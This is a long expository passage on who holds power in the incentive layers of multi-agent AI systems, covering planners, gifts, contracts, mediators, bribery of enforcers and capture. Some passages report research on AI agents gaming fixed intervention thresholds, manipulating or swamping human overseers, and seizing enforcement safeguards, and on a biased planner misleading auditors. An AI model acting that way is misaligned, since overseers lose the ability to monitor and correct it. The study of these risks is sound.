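# Who controls the incentive layer in multi-agent systems of AI agents

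## What the incentive layer is and which powers it contains

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents acting in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' results. The agents may be small programs that learn by trial and error, or language models that trade and negotiate for different owners. Their interests often conflict, and one way to get them to cooperate anyway is to change their rewards. The incentive layer is the set of rules and mechanisms that add to or subtract from the rewards agents get from their task. A central planner can run it by handing out bonuses and fines. Agents can also transfer rewards to one another directly or sign binding contracts. Someone holds power in each of these arrangements, but the arrangement's name doesn't reliably indicate who.

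A company that owns all of its agents needs incentives less, because it can rewrite any agent that misbehaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, points out that when the agents belong to several organisations, no party can rewrite them all. Defection and collusion then appear, and these failures have no equivalent inside a single firm.

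### Why two learners end up with one point each

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest useful model of the problem. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses the following payoffs, with the row agent's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
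| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A reward is the number an agent receives after a move and tries to maximize. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its moves, which in this game is its probability of cooperating. A learning agent shifts its policy towards whatever has earned it more reward. Welfare is the sum of the agents' own task rewards, so it is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

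If an agent's partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns the agent 3*q* points on average, and defecting earns 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1. Defecting earns one point more whatever *q* is, so each update pushes the agent towards defection. The same is true for its partner, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Defecting also lowers the other agent's score by 3 points, but that loss never enters the defector's own reward. The game is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate.

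Baumann and colleagues started two such learners at a 25% chance of cooperating. After 4,000 rounds, the probability that both cooperated was 0.004%, and welfare was 2.02 out of a possible 6. Repeating the game with the same partner allows strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but simple learners tend not to find them. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), agents that ignored how their play affected the other's learning learned to defect in every state of the repeated game.

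Language models reach the same result without any trial and error. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot social dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. The recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step first, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The instruction matters because a model told to look after the group would be playing a different game, without a dilemma.

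### Four changes to the same game

To make cooperation worthwhile, a planner, meaning a central party that observes agents' actions and hands out extra rewards or penalties, can close the one-point gap by fining defectors. Suppose it fines each defector 2 points, though any fine above 1 point would work. After both agents move, the planner observes their moves and imposes the fine before either agent updates its policy. The agents don't have to agree to the scheme or know about it in advance, since they will find out from their rewards. The planner can also create or destroy points, although Baumann and colleagues test a version that may only redistribute them.

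Gifting is one agent voluntarily giving reward to another, with no prior commitment. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let each agent attach a gift to its move, so that points are transferred during play. A gift of 2 lowers the giver's payoff by 2 points and raises the recipient's by 2 whatever moves they make, so defecting still earns each of them one point more than cooperating. In a single round, the giver would always have earned more by giving nothing. If the game repeats or the agents are still learning, however, an agent's later behaviour can depend on the gifts it has received.

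A contract is an agreement, binding once accepted, that moves reward between agents under stated conditions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a version in which only one agent, the proposer, can offer terms, and any other agent can veto them. For example, the terms might require a defector to pay the other agent 2 points after play. If both defect, the two payments cancel. An agent can expect 3 points if it signs and 1 if it rejects the contract, so both sign. Unlike the planner's fine, the contract leaves the total in every cell unchanged.

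The table below shows one agent's own reward under each change.

| Own move / other's move | Original game | Planner fines defectors 2 | Agent gives away 2 | Contract: defector pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A mediator, by contrast, acts only for agents that choose to delegate their move to it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on the delegating agent's behalf if only one does. With the payoffs above, delegating earns 3 against another delegator, 1 against a defector and 4 against an agent that cooperates on its own. Defecting independently earns 1, 1 and 4 against the same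 three opponents. So delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points more when the other agent also delegates.

In that case, control over the action changes hands before play begins, but no points do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses two terms from economics that help here. A decision rule determines which outcomes can happen, and a transfer rule assigns payments and penalties. A mediator works through the decision rule, so strictly speaking it is at the edge of the incentive layer. It belongs in the comparison because it changes what each choice earns, and because somebody has to run it.

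### The five powers

The payoff tables depend on rules that someone has to set. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) lists what the rules of a society of AI agents must specify: which actions they permit, what information agents can see, how to settle conflicts and what happens after a violation. The work of setting these rules can be divided into five powers.

Setting the objective means deciding what the layer should achieve, such as the highest total reward or a more equal split. Proposing rules means choosing the terms, like the 2-point fine. Judging facts means establishing what happened, especially who defected. Executing payments means moving points from one account to another. Admitting or excluding agents means deciding which agents can take part.

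| Power | Planner | Gift | Contract | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The planner's designer | Each agent, for itself | Each agent, for itself | The mediator's designer |
| Proposing rules | The planner | Nobody; the giver just picks an amount | The proposer, subject to the other agent's veto | The mediator or its designer |
| Judging facts | The planner, which sees the actions | Nobody; a gift has no conditions | **A third party or shared system, which must find out who defected** | The mediator, which sees who delegated |
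| Executing payments | The planner | The shared system that moves the points | **A third party or shared system, which must move the points** | No payments; the mediator makes the moves |
| Admitting or excluding | The system's designer; agents cannot opt out | The system's designer; agents need not give | The system's designer; either agent can refuse to sign | The system's designer; agents can decline to delegate |

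Two agents with a contract have no planner above them, but two cells in their column of the table name a party that is neither agent. In the simulations by Christoffersen and colleagues, this party is the software environment, which alters the agents' rewards automatically once they have all accepted the contract, so there is, in their words, "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of incentives, but it assumes that the enforcer, meaning whoever or whatever makes the agreed payments happen, is perfect.

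The contract can fail if that assumption is wrong. Suppose the 2-point payment goes through only with probability *p*. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 4 − 2*p* points on average, which beats the 3 points for cooperating whenever *p* is below one half, and the agents are back in the original dilemma. Even reliable enforcement isn't enough if an agent can bribe the judge. An agent that defects against a cooperator and escapes the payment keeps 4 points, 1 more than it would get by cooperating. It can therefore offer the judge any bribe below 1 point to report that it cooperated, and still gain by defecting.

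In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) argues more generally that equilibria are not self-enforcing. Economists sometimes call them that because nobody gains by deviating, but this assumes that players consider only legal moves and that machinery exists to process information and carry out payments. In what Hurwicz calls the true game, players can also make illegal moves. In the contract example, the tempting one is to defect and keep the points. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves earn less than legal ones. It requires guardians, who may themselves need guarding. Hurwicz does not think this regress has to go on forever, since voters can remove corrupt officials and three guards can watch one another in a circle.

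The other rows also leave out designers. The mediator built by Ivanov and colleagues maximises the summed reward of the agents that have delegated to it, a goal the researchers chose. Rauba and colleagues observe that the designer of such a mechanism may be the human who builds the system or a higher-level agent inside it. The contract's proposer also chooses from options that someone else set. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, the researchers fixed the form of the contract and the proposer chose only the size of the transfer.

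Each of these powers could be assigned differently. Tewolde and colleagues have every agent draft a contract or a mediator, and the agents then choose one draft by approval voting, so the same two arrangements run with a different party holding the power to propose. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, go further and center their design for an economy of agents with different owners on dividing these powers. Agents write the operational rules, software executes them and humans adjudicate. Humans also write the foundational rules, which no agent can alter, and a system-provided clerk agent handles identity and ties each newcomer to a human owner. Ruan and Zhang divide the powers into three branches, while the table divides them into five rows. The finer division is useful because a system can distribute rule-making very widely and still leave one party in control of admission or the overall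 objective.

### Two worries about a centre

People may object to a central planner because it concentrates power or because it is a single point of failure. A planner that sets the fines, judges the facts and collects the money can favour one agent over another or pursue a goal that none of them chose, even when it is working properly. A single point of failure is a component whose loss or corruption stops the whole system from working, which could happen if the planner goes offline or an intruder gets into it.

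In *The Meaning of Decentralization* (2017), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes much the same distinction for computer networks. Architectural decentralisation is about how many machines make up a system and how many can break at once, while political decentralisation is about how many people or organisations ultimately control them. His examples, in the version republished as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean?*, show that a system can have one without the other. A content delivery network spreads its machines widely, but one company controls them. An online community may depend on a single forum whose owners have little power, because everyone has agreed to leave if the owners misbehave. Similarly, running the planner on ten servers protects against a crash but doesn't limit what its operator can do with the fines.

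The payment power alone can be a single point of failure. CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), a guide from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes the attack on Change Healthcare, the country's largest processor of medical claims. In February 2024 hackers got in through a remote access server that lacked multi-factor authentication. Claims processing failed nationwide, and hospitals reported losing more than $1 million a day. This happened without the company abusing its position. The hospitals, pharmacies and insurers were separate organisations, but their claims passed through one clearinghouse. Agents with thousands of bilateral contracts but one shared ledger would be exposed in the same way.

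The two worries overlap in capture, where a party takes control of a rule-keeping body and uses it for its own ends. An intruder who seizes the planner gains all of its powers, so keeping those powers narrow limits the damage from a break-in as well as from an abusive operator.

They still call for different evidence. Testing for concentrated power requires observing a centre that works, to see whether it departs from its stated objective when it would gain by doing so, and how the gains from cooperation are divided. Welfare figures cannot settle these questions. A planner could bring both agents to cooperate and then take a fee of 1.9 points from each. Welfare, measured as the sum of task rewards, would be a perfect 6, but each agent would keep only 1.1 points, barely more than the 1 it had under mutual defection. Each agent's outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses the arrangement,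 matters more than welfare, as does whether the agents can replace the planner.

Testing for a single point of failure requires disrupting the system, by switching off the planner or feeding the judge false reports, and then measuring how far cooperation falls and how quickly it recovers. When Baumann and colleagues switched off the planner, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed. A test of a distributed system must also look for causes that would affect all the parts at once, a problem Buterin calls common mode failure. His example is a blockchain whose nodes all run the same software and therefore share its bugs. Ten judges that run on one language model would have the same weakness.

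## What theory says about a central party that sets the incentives

### A planner that can pay without limit

A planner with unlimited payments can remove the conflict from any social dilemma. Baumann and colleagues point out that it only has to pay each agent the sum of all the other agents' task rewards, on top of the agent's own. Every agent then receives the group's total, so the same outcome is best for all of them. The table applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section.

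| Own move / other's move | Task reward | Planner pays | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cooperating used to earn 1 point less than defecting, whatever the other agent did. Now it earns 2 points more.

The planner needs 6 points to reward mutual cooperation, but it can recover them by charging each agent a flat fee that doesn't depend on the agent's move. The fee lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount in every row of the table, so it can't affect the choice between cooperating and defecting. With a fee of 3 points, the planner breaks even and each agent ends up with 3. With a fee of 5, each agent ends up with 1 point, the same as under mutual defection, and the planner keeps the entire gain from cooperation.

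In practice the planner may have to learn which payments work. This is harder than ordinary trial and error because welfare depends on what the agents do, and the payments affect it only by changing what the agents learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner look one learning step ahead. If θᵢ is the number that sets agent *i*'s policy, Δθᵢ is the agent's next update and *V* is welfare, then for small updates

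*V*(θ + Δθ) ≈ *V*(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢ*V*(θ)

where ∇ᵢ*V* is how fast welfare rises as θᵢ increases. The planner's payments influence Δθᵢ, and it adjusts them to make the right-hand side as large as possible. An agent can't protect itself by hiding its internal parameters, because the planner can estimate them from the agent's past moves and use the estimates instead.

The method does not depend on what *V* stands for, so if the designer replaces welfare with player 1's reward alone, the planner will follow the same procedure to increase that reward. The following example is an illustration that Baumann and colleagues did not run.

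A planner wants player 1 to score as highly as possible. It offers player 2 a bonus of 2 points for cooperating and offers player 1 nothing. Against a cooperator, player 2 now earns 5 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates either way. Player 1's payoffs haven't changed, so it defects. Player 1 gets a task reward of 4 and player 2 gets 0, so welfare is 4 instead of the 6 that a welfare-maximising planner would have reached.

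An auditor could easily miss this. Without a planner, both agents would have defected and welfare would have been 2, so the biased planner can truthfully report that it doubled welfare. Even player 2 has gained, because the bonus leaves it with 2 points instead of 1. The planner can also take that gain away by dropping the bonus and fining player 2 two points for defecting. Player 2 still cooperates but ends up with 0. Since it never defects, the planner never collects the fine and has no payments on record.

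### Who counts in the welfare function

A promise to leave nobody worse off would rule out that last version but still leave the planner a great deal of freedom. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study a planner that taxes some agents and subsidises others under two restrictions. The taxes and subsidies must sum to zero, so the planner can't keep any money. Each agent must also end up with at least its baseline payoff, which is normally what it would have earned without the planner. Economists call this second restriction individual rationality, and it matters most when agents can leave.

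Yan and colleagues prove that any scheme meeting both conditions gives each agent its baseline payoff plus a share of the surplus, which is the increase in the agents' total payoff. The planner can choose any shares that aren't negative and sum to one. Their theorems cover games in which each agent picks a number, such as a price, but the same calculation works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The baseline there is 1 point each and the surplus is 4, so equal shares give each agent 3 points. If the planner assigns the whole surplus to agent 1, it moves 2 points from agent 2 to agent 1 whenever they cooperate, and they end up with 5 and 1. This split is allowed because agent 2 still gets its baseline payoff.

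The planner also chooses which outcome to aim for through its welfare function. A utilitarian function is the sum of payoffs used so far. A weighted function first multiplies each agent's payoff by a priority that the planner assigns. With three or more agents and some technical conditions on the payoffs, individual rationality requires only that the sum of payoffs not fall below the baseline, even when the planner's priorities are lopsided. Among the outcomes that meet this requirement, the planner can reach whichever one its function ranks highest.

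If the planner weights agents very unequally, it can use up the whole surplus, which Yan and colleagues call the agent priority paradox. The planner gives up total payoff to raise the payoffs of the agents it favours, until the total falls to the baseline. After taxes and subsidies, every agent, including the favoured ones, then gets exactly what it had before. The outcome can still score well on the planner's function, which counts payoffs before the transfers.

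In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, four firms compete on price and the planner weights their profits 1, 10, 13 and 4. Without the floor, this function would have pushed the firms' combined profit from 4.16 to below zero, so the floor takes effect. The planner's score rises substantially, and each firm's profit after transfers stays the same. All four prices rise, by between 8% and 30%. The researchers suggest that governments could use such a scheme to manage inflation or deflation. But the function includes only the firms' profits, so it leaves out the losses of customers who pay the higher prices.

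A planner can also choose to include outsiders. In another simulation, the function penalizes pollution and gives extra weight to two firms that use clean energy. Total production falls and the clean firms gain market share, while all four firms again keep their baseline profits. The mathematics is the same in both simulations, and the results differ because of what somebody wrote into the function. Letting the agents' owners vote on the weights would give them that choice, but someone would still have to decide who gets a vote.

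*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) describes a planner that defines a system loss, a number that measures how far the group is from its goal. The planner calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would reduce the loss, and pays the agent at that rate. Each agent then chooses the action that pays best after subtracting its own private costs. If the loss and the costs are smooth and convex, meaning roughly that they have a single lowest point and no other dips, the only equilibrium is the outcome with the lowest combined loss and costs.

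In Grassi's example, two agents must together produce a target amount. Production is free for agent 2 but costly for agent 1, and only agent 1 knows the cost. The planner pays both agents for closing the gap to the target. Agent 1 ends up producing nothing and agent 2 produces everything, even though the planner never learns agent 1's cost.

This is useful because planners rarely know what each agent's work costs. But alignment here means alignment with the planner's objective, and Grassi leaves whether that objective reflects human values outside the paper's scope. The payments also don't have to balance, and Grassi has not investigated whether agents would join voluntarily, so the design lacks both restrictions that Yan and colleagues impose. The payment formula includes a term that an agent's own action can't affect, which gives the planner the same freedom as the flat fee in the Prisoner's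 Dilemma.

### The same instrument with two objectives

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) formally compares an altruistic planner with a biased one. The planner controls information rather than pay, so the results apply to the incentive layer only by analogy. Agents decide one after another whether, say, a restaurant is good. Each agent sees what its predecessors chose and receives a private signal that is correct with some probability, which the planner can change at a cost. The altruistic planner wants agents to choose correctly, while the biased planner wants them all to pick the restaurant whether it's good or not.

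The altruistic planner never gains by making signals worse. It improves them most when opinion is evenly divided, and stops once opinion is strong. The biased planner sometimes improves signals too, for example when opinion leans slightly its way and more evidence would probably strengthen that lean. But once opinion is favourable enough, it degrades the signals to just below the quality at which an agent would act on them, so agents ignore their own evidence and copy the crowd.

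Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the planner and the agents, who were deciding whether to buy a car. When the car was bad, a planner biased toward sales cut the agents' welfare by 40 to 50%, whether it was a language model or followed the mathematically optimal policy. This happened even though the planner knew no more than the agents and couldn't lie or select evidence, and the agents could see how accurate it had made each signal.

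The agents could observe every decision and still lost about half their welfare, so transparency alone may not be enough to control a planner. In some situations both kinds of planner improve the signals, and an observer who saw only those situations couldn't tell which kind it was. When the restaurant is good, the biased planner's goal coincides with the agents' interests. An evaluation therefore has to include cases where the suspected objective and the stated one would lead to different actions.

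### Why a team may need an outsider

The planners that set pay in the examples above could see what each agent did. Often a central party can see only the joint result, and then it may also need the right to keep the agents' money. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the problem, which comes from a 1982 article of the same name by the economist Bengt Holmstrom. Several agents each choose how much effort to make, and none can observe the others' effort, so the team can base pay only on total output.

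Suppose a team has two agents, and each gives up 6 points by working but adds 10 to the team's output. Each agent's work creates a net gain of 4 points, so both should work. But if they share the output equally, an agent that works receives only 5 of the 10 points it adds and loses 1 point overall, so neither works and both get nothing.

No other way of dividing the output solves this. If both agents work, output is 20 and they have 8 points between them after costs. If one shirks, output is 10, and the team can't tell which one did. To deter both from shirking, each agent's pay when output is 10 must be no higher than what it would net if both worked. The two payments can therefore total at most 8. If the team must hand out all 10 points, at least one agent will do better by shirking.

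The team needs a way to lose those points. It could threaten to destroy them, but when the time came, the agents would have every reason to share them instead. Holmstrom (1982) concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that this gives a principal, or outside owner, the new role of running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget. He suggested that firms which partly separate ownership from labour therefore have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

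In the example, an outsider pays each agent 10 if output reaches 20 and otherwise keeps all the output. An agent whose partner works now gains 4 points by working and gets nothing by shirking, so the agents may both choose to work. The scheme doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that expects its partner to shirk would lose 6 points by working. The outsider earns nothing if both work.

The outsider would therefore prefer the team to fail. It can offer one agent 5 points to shirk, which is more than the 4 the agent would net by working. Output falls to 10, and the outsider keeps all of it, gaining 5 points after paying the bribe. The other agent works unpaid and loses 6. Any bribe between 4 and 10 points would leave both the outsider and the shirker better off. If the agents expect this, neither has a reason to work, and the original problem returns.

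The bribe illustrates a more general argument that Eswaran and Kotwal made in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984), in reply to proposals of this kind. They showed that a third party allowed to break the budget faces temptations of its own, so the promised equilibrium may not be credible. They used this to explain why organisations so often pay for active monitoring, even though a budget-breaking scheme would save the cost of supervision.

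Some contracts can punish a team without enriching an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes every agent but one when output is low. In a team of two, a lottery would pick one agent to pay a large fine, and the other would receive the fine along with the 10 points of output, so no money would leave the team. A shirker that cares only about its average result still expects 5 points and will shirk, but one that is sufficiently afraid of the fine will work. The agents in Baumann and colleagues' simulations maximise their average reward, so this contract wouldn't deter them. The contract also requires someone to run the lottery honestly.

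A planner that can see individual actions doesn't have this problem. It can fine the agent that shirked and give the money to the agent that worked, so the budget balances and the planner gains nothing from failure. A planner that can judge individual actions therefore doesn't need the right to keep money. This is better if its judgments are reliable, because a planner with no stake in the outcome has less reason to want the team to fail. However, an agent could still bribe the planner.

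### Who guards the guardian

The team could appoint a watcher to report any bribe, but the outsider could bribe the watcher too. The same problem arises with a second watcher appointed to watch the first, and so on. Hurwicz thought voters or a circle of guards could stop this regress.

The team example shows why the regress can stop after a few steps even if everyone involved is corruptible. The outsider makes 10 points when one agent shirks but has to pay that agent more than 4, which leaves less than 6 to buy silence. Suppose any of three watchers can expose the deal, and each will keep quiet only for a bribe of at least 2 points, perhaps because it risks losing a deposit. Bribing all three would take at least 6 points, so the outsider would lose points on the scheme.

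This depends on the watchers needing separate bribes. If one company runs all three, the outsider has to make only one deal, and watchers that share a language model have a similar weakness. The voting rule also matters. If two watchers are needed to expose the outsider, the outsider can bribe two of them for 4 points, pay the agent slightly more than 4, and keep almost 2. The watchers' deposits also have to grow with the amount of money at stake. Three watchers who could protect one team from a 10-point temptation would fail if the same outsider handled a thousand teams and could bribe the watchers to stay silent about all the teams at once.

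*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the same idea to markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It recommends several independent bodies with the authority to monitor a market, investigate incidents and intervene. Human overseers can fail even if they aren't corrupt, and the paper adds that they will need protection from being manipulated or swamped with information by the agents they oversee.

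A different reply is to choose rules that the operator can't break without somebody noticing. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li developed this idea for auctions in *Credible Auctions* (2020). They call a set of rules credible if the operator can't profit from any deviation that would escape the participants' notice. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. But the bidders can't see each other's bids, so the auctioneer can invent a rival bid of 99 and charge that without the winner knowing. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it would notice any other charge.

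Akbarpour and Li proved that no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can be credible, simple for bidders and finished in a single round. The second-price auction is attractive because it is simple. Bidders can just bid what the item is worth to them, whereas in a first-price auction they have to guess how far below that to bid. An open ascending auction is both credible and simple, but it takes many rounds.

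By the same test, agents can check some of the planner's schemes but not others. If the rule is that a defector is fined 2 points, an agent knows its own move and will notice a wrongful fine. If the rule is to pay each agent the sum of everyone else's rewards, an agent in a large group can't check the payment because it doesn't know what the others earned. The planner could understate their rewards and keep the difference. So the scheme that aligns the agents most completely also requires them to trust the planner's figures. Grassi's prices have the same problem because they depend on every agent's actions.

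Even when the rules are credible, an agent that notices a wrongful fine needs somewhere to complain, or at least the option of leaving. The outsider who bribes a worker also follows the published payment rule exactly, since output was 10 and the rule lets the outsider keep the money. Catching the bribe requires someone who can see side payments.

Secrecy can also be useful to an honest operator. Tomašev and colleagues argue that advanced agents will learn to stay just below any fixed limit that triggers an intervention. They recommend changing, hidden criteria like those of a financial audit. But an agent that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether the operator applied them fairly. An operator that hides its rules so agents can't game them gives up the protection that Akbarpour and Li describe, and would need independent auditors who can see the criteria.

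### Capture of the enforcement machinery

Tomašev and colleagues also set out the argument that a strong centre is prone to capture. They are concerned with what they call "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that arises from many narrower agents working together, although no single agent has it. To make such a collective safe, they propose a controlled market with monitoring, reputation systems and automatic halts. They accept that this requires some central enforcement.

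Whoever gained control of that enforcement machinery could switch off the safeguards, bypass them or, in the worst case, use them as weapons. These safeguards include the power to freeze an agent's account. Tomašev and colleagues say that powerful human interests or the collective of agents itself could take control.

Their proposed remedies don't fully avoid the problem. They recommend preventing any agent, owner or group from gaining an outsized share of power and computing resources, which would leave fewer parties strong enough to take over the centre. But whoever measures those shares and enforces the limits is another central power. To prevent capture itself, they call for technical and social solutions that keep the governors accountable and incorruptible, but they don't explain how to achieve this.

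The argument shows that capture would be serious, but not how likely it is. Tomašev and colleagues offer no model of when a party would attempt it or of how much centralisation is too much. Weighing the potential gain against the bribes required suggests a partial answer. Capture becomes more tempting as more reward flows through the centre, and less tempting as the number of people an attacker must separately corrupt rises. Dividing the powers among several parties increases that number.

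### Why AI may strengthen the centre anyway

More reward may well flow through the centre, because AI could make central control more efficient. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI removes that obstacle.

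The model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Each of the three decides how much to invest in the business before they divide the proceeds. Owning an asset, such as a shop and its ovens, strengthens a party's bargaining position and so gives it more reason to invest. The question is who should own the assets to maximise what the three produce together.

Whether central ownership is better depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which an investment's return increases when headquarters directs the assets jointly. Local autonomy α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of an investment's value that a manager could realise alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could realise 20% of the value alone, central ownership is certain to be better when coordination raises returns by more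 than 60%.

This assumes that headquarters can make use of the assets. If a café is worthless without the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the manager can't pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens. The manager should then own them, as Hayek concluded. AI weakens this case for manager ownership by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and the condition on λ then applies again.

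AI also increases how much headquarters can handle. In an extended model with *N* managers, where headquarters can process the information from only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten managers and α still at 20%, a multiplier above 6.2 is enough to make centralisation more efficient if headquarters can handle two of them. If it can handle all ten, a multiplier of 1.25 is enough. These are sufficient conditions, so centralisation can be more efficient even where they don't hold.

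As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. They also cite the growing market share of large retail chains. These cases fit the argument, but the technology was much simpler than the AI in the model, and other causes could have contributed.

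The model is about efficiency, and its headquarters cannot lie, take bribes or pursue a private goal. It therefore doesn't refute the capture argument, and both may be right. A centre that coordinates better will attract more business, which makes it a more valuable target for capture. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

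Such a centre might also no longer need incentives. Grassi argues for prices because agents have private costs, but concedes that prices would have no informational advantage if all costs were public and the planner could assign actions directly. With better information, a company that owns all its agents might therefore replace payments with orders, but a planner would still have to pay agents with different owners.

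Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several conditions under which decentralised control would remain better. Some knowledge may be hard to write down, particularly about rare cases with little data. Distance causes delays, so an agent that must react within milliseconds can't wait for instructions. Contracts can't cover every contingency, and more machines may create more contingencies, so local agents may need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Turbulent periods also favour people who can respond on the spot.

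They expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Law and public preference are different, because they can block centralisation even where it would be more efficient. Competition rules can stop mergers, privacy rules can stop companies from pooling data, and interoperability rules can help smaller rivals enter a market. People may also insist that a human judge pass sentence, however good the alternative is.

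Easier copying of knowledge could also favour local control. If AI lets headquarters pass its own expertise to local managers, they may be able to run things that only the centre could run before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect the centre to have the advantage where assets depend heavily on one another.

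## What theory says about gifts and bilateral contracts

### Why gifts leave a one-shot game unchanged

Agents could pay one another instead of relying on a planner that might be biased or bribed. The simplest payment is a gift, but gifts can't stop agents from defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for any game in which all agents choose once and at the same time.

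Whatever move an agent picks, it earns more by attaching no gift, because the others choose without seeing the gift and so can't respond to it. No agent therefore gives anything in a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. When every gift is zero, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the pure-strategy equilibria of the game with gifts match those of the original one to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

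Gifts can do more in a game that already has a good equilibrium. In the version of the Stag Hunt that Wang and colleagues analyse, two agents earn 2 points each if they hunt together. Foraging always earns 1 point, and an agent that hunts alone loses 6. The game has one equilibrium where both agents hunt and another where both forage, but hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts with a probability above 7/8. Learners that start out unsure whether their partner will hunt therefore tend to end up foraging.

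Wang and colleagues calculated which starting policies lead idealised learners to hunt together. Gifts enlarged that set, and larger gifts enlarged it more. They attribute this to gifts early in training making hunting less risky, since a gift of 10 turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 4. This explanation is incomplete, because in a single round the partner's gift arrives whether the agent hunts or forages, so it doesn't change which move is better. The benefit must therefore come from how gifts alter the course of learning. The learners stop giving by the time they settle.

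In repeated games, gifts can also create new equilibria, although Wang and colleagues offer only preliminary results on them.

In the one-shot dilemma, an agent would need to make a promise before play, such as "I will pay you 2 points if you cooperate". If the other agent believed the promise, its best move would change. But once the other agent has cooperated, the promiser does better by keeping its points, so something has to enforce the promise.

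### A contract that makes cooperation the only equilibrium

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), another version of the paper by Christoffersen and colleagues, assumes this commitment. A formal contract specifies how much reward the agents transfer to one another for each state of the environment and each combination of moves. The transfers always sum to zero. If any agent vetoes the proposed contract, everyone plays the original game.

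The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents try to keep their losses small. The contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5 points. In the last two columns, the other agent also pays the proposer 1 point for signing.

| Own move / other's move | Original game | Defector pays 1.5 | Proposer, after signing payment | Other agent, after signing payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
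| Defect / cooperate | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Cooperate / defect | −3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect / defect | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Without a contract, defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other agent does, so both defect and end up with −2. With the fine, cooperating earns 0.5 points more whatever the other does. The signing payment is the same for every move, so it affects how the agents divide the gain but not which moves they choose.

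Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts is jointly optimal, meaning it produces the highest possible welfare. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent's threat to veto a contract it would benefit from signing.

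The theorem's main assumptions are that the agents and the contract can observe everything relevant, the set of permitted contracts is rich enough, only one agent can propose, and enforcement is certain. In the proof, agent 1 proposes the contract, *V*\* is the highest welfare the agents can reach, and *V*ᵢ is what agent *i* gets if somebody vetoes the contract.

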